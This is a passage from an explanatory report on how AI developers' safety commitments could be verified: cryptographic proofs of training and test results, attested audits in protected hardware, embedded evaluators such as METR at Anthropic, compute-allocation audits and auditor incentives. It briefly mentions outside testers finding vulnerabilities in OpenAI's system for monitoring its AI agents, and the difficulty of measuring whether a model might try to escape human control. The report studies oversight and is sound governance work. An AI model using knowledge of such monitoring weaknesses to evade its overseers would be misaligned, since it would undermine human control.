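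A few questions are enough because two different polynomials, the formulas behind curves such as y = x³ + 2x, agree at very few points. Two different cubic curves meet at no more than three points, so if the verifier picks a point at random from a billion billion possibilities, the chance that they agree there is at most three in a billion billion. Proof systems encode the equations as polynomials so that one false number changes the curve almost everywhere. A standard technique called sumcheck lets a verifier check a sum of a billion terms in 30 rounds of questions. Additional randomness hides the private numbers.

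Such a proof is quick to check but slow to produce. It must account for every intermediate value and needs exact arithmetic, often with 256-bit numbers, while AI chips are fast at approximate arithmetic with short numbers.

Researchers have applied these proofs to both training and test results. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to prove that a model was trained correctly on a particular dataset without revealing the model or the dataset. Each new proof incorporates the previous one, so the final proof is equally quick to check however long the training lasted. Two later systems, *VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), handle much larger models by proving only a light form of fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights.

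*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to prove a test score by proving that the model produced each answer and then combining the proofs. Every proof includes a fingerprint of the weights, so outsiders can check that the same model gave all the answers. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) is a faster system for the same kind of proof. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test material, so the developer can't adjust the model to the questions. This method proves only how the finished model performs, although the paper calls it a proof of training, so the computation needed doesn't depend on the length of the training run.

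| | What one proof covers | Parameters | Time to produce | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | One more training update | 10 million | About 15 minutes | 0.13 seconds |
| *VeriLoRA* | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes | 12 to 47 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One fine-tuning step | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds | Under 0.2 seconds |
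| South and colleagues | One token of output | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds |
| *Jolt Atlas* | One run of the model | About 250,000 | 14 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | A score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |

The teams used different hardware and measured different things, so the times are only roughly comparable. Liang and colleagues added up separate benchmarks of the main operations instead of timing a complete proof. The first row gives the published figures for Abbaszadeh and colleagues' system, as Liang and colleagues cite them, but an earlier preprint reported 22 minutes. *zkDL* (2023) needed less than a second per update for another network with 10 million parameters, so proving time depends on the kind of network as well as its size.

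### The distance to a frontier model

Proving test results has become much faster in two years. In 2024, the best system for large models took almost 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens, or about 0.39 seconds per token. Xia and colleagues list a 2026 result from the company Attestable, which proved the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on a single H100 chip. At that speed, a test that produced a million tokens would take a little over five hours to prove. The hypothetical frontier model is about 16 times as large, with 500 billion parameters, but proving a test on a model of that size now looks possible.

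Proofs of training are much further from being practical. *VeriLoRA* reports that its proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning steps, and Xia and colleagues measured a ratio of between 5,000 and 11,000 for a model with 7 billion parameters. Even at 1,000 times, proving the 87-day run on the same 20,000 chips would take about 238 years. To keep up with the training, the developer would need 20 million more chips. A full run would also take more proving than the light fine-tuning in these experiments, because it changes every weight.

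Xia and colleagues suggest that the developer commit to every training step as it happens and later prove only a random sample. If the developer proved one step in 1,000, the proofs would cost about as much as the training itself. As with any spot check, a single false step would probably go undetected.

### Tests inside protected hardware

If a developer and an auditor are willing to trust a hardware maker, they can get a similar result with far less computation. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run the test inside a trusted execution environment, the protected area of a processor described in the previous section.

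The auditor agrees on the test with the regulator and loads it in encrypted form. The developer loads the encrypted model. Neither the auditor nor the developer sees what the other loaded. The processor runs the test and signs a statement that links the result to fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions. The statement goes into a public log. Customers can later use the model inside protected hardware too, and check that its fingerprint matches the one in the log.

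The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's cloud service. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks.

| | Protected processor | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on a multiple-choice knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

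Most of the slowdown came from using ordinary processors instead of the GPUs that normally run AI models. A million tokens would take more than six days on the protected processor, compared with 83 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use. The protected processor also had too little memory for the full model, so they tested a compressed copy, which probably explains part of its lower score. Their design includes a signed statement that the copy came from the original, but the two may still behave differently.

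Everyone has to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon. Because Amazon has ties to Anthropic, an outsider might not accept Amazon's hardware as neutral for an audit of Claude. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose which result to believe. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the weights or the questions.

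### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of a good test result doesn't show that customers are using the tested model. South and colleagues would let a customer challenge any answer, and the developer would then have to prove that a model with the same fingerprint as the tested one produced it. The developer can answer customers at once and produce the proof later, so challenges don't slow down the service. Each challenge covers only one answer, but if the developer used a different model for 1% of answers and couldn't predict the challenges, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

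Proof systems usually work on a copy of the model with rounded weights, so the proved answer may differ slightly from the one the customer received. Researchers have also shown that a proof can be valid without establishing that a model of the advertised size produced the answer.

A transcript of one run also can't show that the developer didn't secretly train another model. Shavit therefore combines transcripts with a register of chips and random physical inspections. If the world had 10 million advanced chips, inspectors would need to make roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of finding any run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But the chips would need the logging feature, which current chips don't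 have.

Cryptography can't make a poor test informative, either. Liang and colleagues warn against treating their certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety. It shows that the model got a certain score on certain questions, and someone still has to judge whether those questions would reveal the danger.

A pre-training commitment is about what the developer will do later, and even a perfect proof shows only what has already happened. When Schelling's buyer makes a bet, he changes what he will want to do when the seller names a price. Proving that a model passed a test does not change the developer's reasons to release the weights or skip the next test. The proof can influence the developer's later conduct only if the developer needs it to get something it wants, such as the return of a bond or the next stage of a licence.

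### The example promise with proofs

These tools are most useful for the test clause. The evaluator could publish the fingerprint of its plan before the run, and the developer could commit to the finished weights. A zero-knowledge proof or an attested audit could then establish the score. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, committing to the weights took between 124 and 142 seconds per billion parameters. If that rate held, committing to the hypothetical model's weights would take 17 to 20 hours on one chip, which is short compared with an 87-day run.

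The result would show that the agreed test took place on a particular model by a particular date. It wouldn't show that the staff had waited for the test before using the model, because they could use it without producing any proof. The clause would also have to cover checkpoints, since one saved the day before the run ended would have a different fingerprint but be almost as useful as the final model.

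For the weights clause, a proof can't show that no copy exists elsewhere. A fingerprint could help after a leak, because the developer can't plausibly deny that a matching file found online is its model. However, a file that doesn't match could still be the same model with a trivial change.

A developer could support the waiting clause by publishing fingerprints of the successor's settings and data before training it. This would show outsiders that those files existed by a certain date, but not whether the earlier model helped prepare them, because a file has the same fingerprint whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

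## Who decides whether a commitment has been broken?

A file's fingerprint can't show who wrote the file, but an investigator who can read the developer's logs and question its staff may find out. Suppose that on the 40th day of the 60-day wait, an engineer has the new model repair a program that filters training text for its successor. Someone has to discover this, and then someone has to rule on whether the repair counts as helping to build the successor.

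Bonds, escrow, contracts and licences all depend on those two steps. Without them, the holder of a bond doesn't know whether to keep the money, and a regulator doesn't know whether to grant the next permission.

### Boards, auditors, examiners and employees

| | Access | Independence from the developer | Expertise | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Can demand any document | Low | Relies heavily on managers' briefings | Can stop a release at once |
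| Hired auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Varies widely | Can refuse to approve the company's claims |
| Embedded evaluator | Close to an employee's | Depends on who pays and who can end the access | High in specialist groups, but few people have it | Can report and publish, within agreed limits |
| Government examiner | Whatever the law compels | High, though politicians may interfere | Limited by recruitment and pay | Can start a process that ends in fines or orders |
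| Expert panel | What the two sides submit | High if both sides appoint it | High | Can bind both sides if the contract says so |
| Whistleblower | Whatever the job reveals | Still an employee, perhaps with shares | High in one area | Can only alert others |

A board has the best access and the most immediate power, but its members would have to rule against their own company. Under the September accord, each company must hire an outside auditor by December 31, but that auditor reports to a committee of its board. A whistleblower may be the only person willing to reveal that colleagues used a model early, but usually sees only part of what happened. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on an expert panel to verify artificial general intelligence, but dropped the arrangement within months.

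Investigators also need a claim they can check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. This is less of a problem for the example promise, because its clauses concern what the developer does, not how dangerous the model is.

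### Evaluators with a desk at the company

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers give embedded evaluators access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. Anthropic announced the first partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, on September 18. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators can observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them, talk to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Such access could reveal a breach of the waiting clause. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

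METR followed on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

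METR had worked with Anthropic before on less generous terms. For a September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the Risk Report.

| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
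|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days' access to the model | Could review and edit the text |
| Review of the section on misalignment, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
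| Embedded team, from October 15 | Nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team | No veto, but can require redactions |

METR was a critical reviewer despite restrictive terms. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing from their review and that they changed none of their conclusions.

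Still, an evaluator inside a company may be unable to make the company fix the faults it finds. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its live systems, but METR has not verified this. Deep access also makes the evaluator a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

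Anthropic also publishes some measurements itself, including the loss curve and capability scores that Kaplan released in December. These let outsiders follow the company's progress, but they can't recalculate the scores because only Anthropic can run the model.

### What METR was shown, and what it concluded

METR's assessment of research acceleration is the most thorough outside investigation of what the waiting clause covers. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it between August 12 and October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

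Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the computing used in each, staff numbers and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, singles out another useful record, the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. An investigator would need that date to decide when the 60 days began. METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

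Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Their main analysis used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Analysis | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
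| Range under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR said the last figure may be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model sped them up about 12 times on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Someone who sets up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for the chips to run them.

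Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite these uncertainties. The redactions make the finding harder to check. METR warned that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted this, but argued that the redacted details could show other developers how to go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a suggestion that Congress use its subpoena power, which no private evaluator has, to see the rest.

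METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between safety work and improving capabilities. Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny gives no reason.

### Auditing how a company uses its chips

Larsen and Dean (2026) made a detailed proposal for auditing that division in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published twelve days after METR's report. Under their Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, a company would log everything that runs on its chips, sort the entries by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would verify the totals.

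Each entry would give the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours, along with details that depend on the work:

| Kind of work | What else the company logs |
|---|---|
| Research and development | The person responsible, the code and datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents it started |
| Serving customers | The customer's account, the model, the amount of text and whether it feeds into training |
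| The company's own use of models | The account, the model, the text and any AI research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | The person responsible, the model, the amount of text and the work it monitors |

The log in the third row would be especially useful for checking the waiting clause. It would record which model an employee used, usually what they asked it, and whether the exchange launched a research job, which a provider's records and a chip's reports would not. An investigator could use it to find the engineer who repaired the filtering program on day 40.

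The company would next convert different chips into a common unit and separate capabilities research from everything else, using both AI and human reviewers. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit that the boundary is hard to define. Their invented example shows how an AI company might divide its computing before and after deliberately slowing down:

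| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The published report would also list discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, estimate the error rate, and describe perhaps 30 projects labelled as something other than capabilities research. These projects would be chosen at random, with larger ones more likely to be selected. If 10% of the computing labelled this way belonged under capabilities, 30 independent draws would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If the share were 1%, the chance would be 26%. Readers would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

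*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditor's task into confirming that the computing it can see matches the company's claims and confirming that there is no computing it can't see. To verify a delay in internal use, the auditor would have to establish that none of the company's own work ran the restricted model.

Larsen and Dean do not think their basic method could withstand a company with strong reasons to cheat. In a supplement to *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure. No audit has tested this estimate. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

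An error of that size matters more for some promises than for others. If a company promised to cut capabilities research from 66% of its computing to 20%, an auditor who could be wrong by six percentage points would still notice a failure to cut at all. But in an invented fleet of 500,000 chips, a 6% error is 30,000 chips, more than the hypothetical training run used. A few hundred employees using a model early would need far fewer chips, so individual log entries are more useful than totals for checking the waiting clause.

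The disclosures need a penalty for lying, too. Larsen and Dean would first put them in the framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to documents that carry greater liability, such as a company's financial reports. They expect executives to check the figures carefully themselves if they might have to answer for false ones.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required heavily polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories.

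Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants then polluted less, which suggests that the old reports had allowed them to avoid cutting pollution.

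Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A second inspector can also measure a chimney again, whereas two honest evaluators may disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous. Without a second reading to contradict the first, an auditor can more easily please the client. The lesson probably applies best to promises that can be checked, such as a promise that no one will use the model before the evaluator reports.

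Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture resembles the one that failed in Gujarat, because Anthropic chose its evaluator and pays it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has reason to stay on good terms with developers.

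METR avoids the fee but still depends on the company's goodwill. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Few people have the right expertise, and the companies they evaluate are among the most likely to want to hire them.

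### Private verifiers under public supervision

ARI's federal plan would bring in private verifiers in phases, one area of risk at a time. In the first phase, government examiners would do all the verification, in teams modelled partly on those the Federal Reserve uses to permanently supervise the largest banks. The second phase would begin once an official certified that there were enough qualified private verifiers, and each developer would then also hire one from an approved list. In the third phase, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another.

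The second verifier would make leniency risky for the first. If their findings differed markedly, the regulator would review both, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers. ARI would also rotate verifiers and cap the share of revenue that each could earn from one developer. The cap would need to be set carefully, because with only about five frontier developers, a verifier with no other clients would earn at least 20% of its revenue from one of them.

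Private verifiers would judge only whether a developer follows its published framework. In every phase, the government would still decide whether the framework is good enough and would decide on any penalty. It would also keep doing some examinations itself, so that its staff could reproduce a verifier's work.

An industry standards body would give companies more influence. American stockbrokers have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for its members, examines them and fines them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Such a body can draw on its members' expertise, but there are so few frontier developers that the companies under investigation would make up most of the membership. ARI rules out this model and would give verifiers no part in writing the standards.

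Another option is to reward developers for submitting to private checks. SB 813, a California bill from 2025, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify developers, and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits over harm. This protection would encourage developers to take part, but it would also make a lenient certificate more valuable. Under ARI's plan, passing an examination would give a developer no protection from lawsuits. Verifiers might get some protection at first, while government examiners checked the same things, but they would lose it as the public came to rely on verifiers.

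### When the developer disputes the finding

METR's figures show how much can depend on the burden of proof. Suppose that a promised duty began once AI progress reached twice its earlier rate. METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, so whichever side bore the burden would lose. The accuser could not prove that progress had reached the threshold, and the developer could not prove that it hadn't.

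In an ordinary American contract case, the party alleging a breach must show that the breach more likely than not occurred. An estimate of 1.9 would narrowly favour the developer. That rule suits cases in which both sides can obtain the evidence. A court can order a developer to hand over documents, but a provider first needs some grounds for suing. ARI divides the burden of proof. The government would have to justify an emergency order, but doubt about a safeguard would count against the developer, which would have to stop in the meantime.

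A developer that has to stop a model while a complaint is decided loses sales, and if any complaint could stop a model, competitors could easily file one to delay the developer. Letting the developer continue is worst for the weights clause, because a later ruling can't undo publication. For the waiting clause, a ruling that takes longer than 60 days can punish a breach but not prevent it.

Builders face a similar problem, because a project can't stop for every dispute. The 1999 standard contract from FIDIC, an international federation of consulting engineers, provides for a standing board of one or three experts. The board has 84 days to decide a dispute. Both sides must then comply at once, and the decision stands unless a settlement or arbitration changes it. This keeps work moving, but 84 days is longer than the entire wait in the example promise.

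Rules on appeals mostly protect the accused. A broker penalised by FINRA can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a federal court, and most penalties are on hold while the Commission considers the case. Under ARI's plan, a court ruling that upheld an emergency order could be appealed in the normal way. Someone who thinks a developer was treated too leniently usually has fewer options. A compute provider, for example, can't sue under the state laws on safety frameworks.

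An evaluator that disagrees with a company may have no way to appeal. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's policy left that judgement to Anthropic, and METR could only publish its disagreement.
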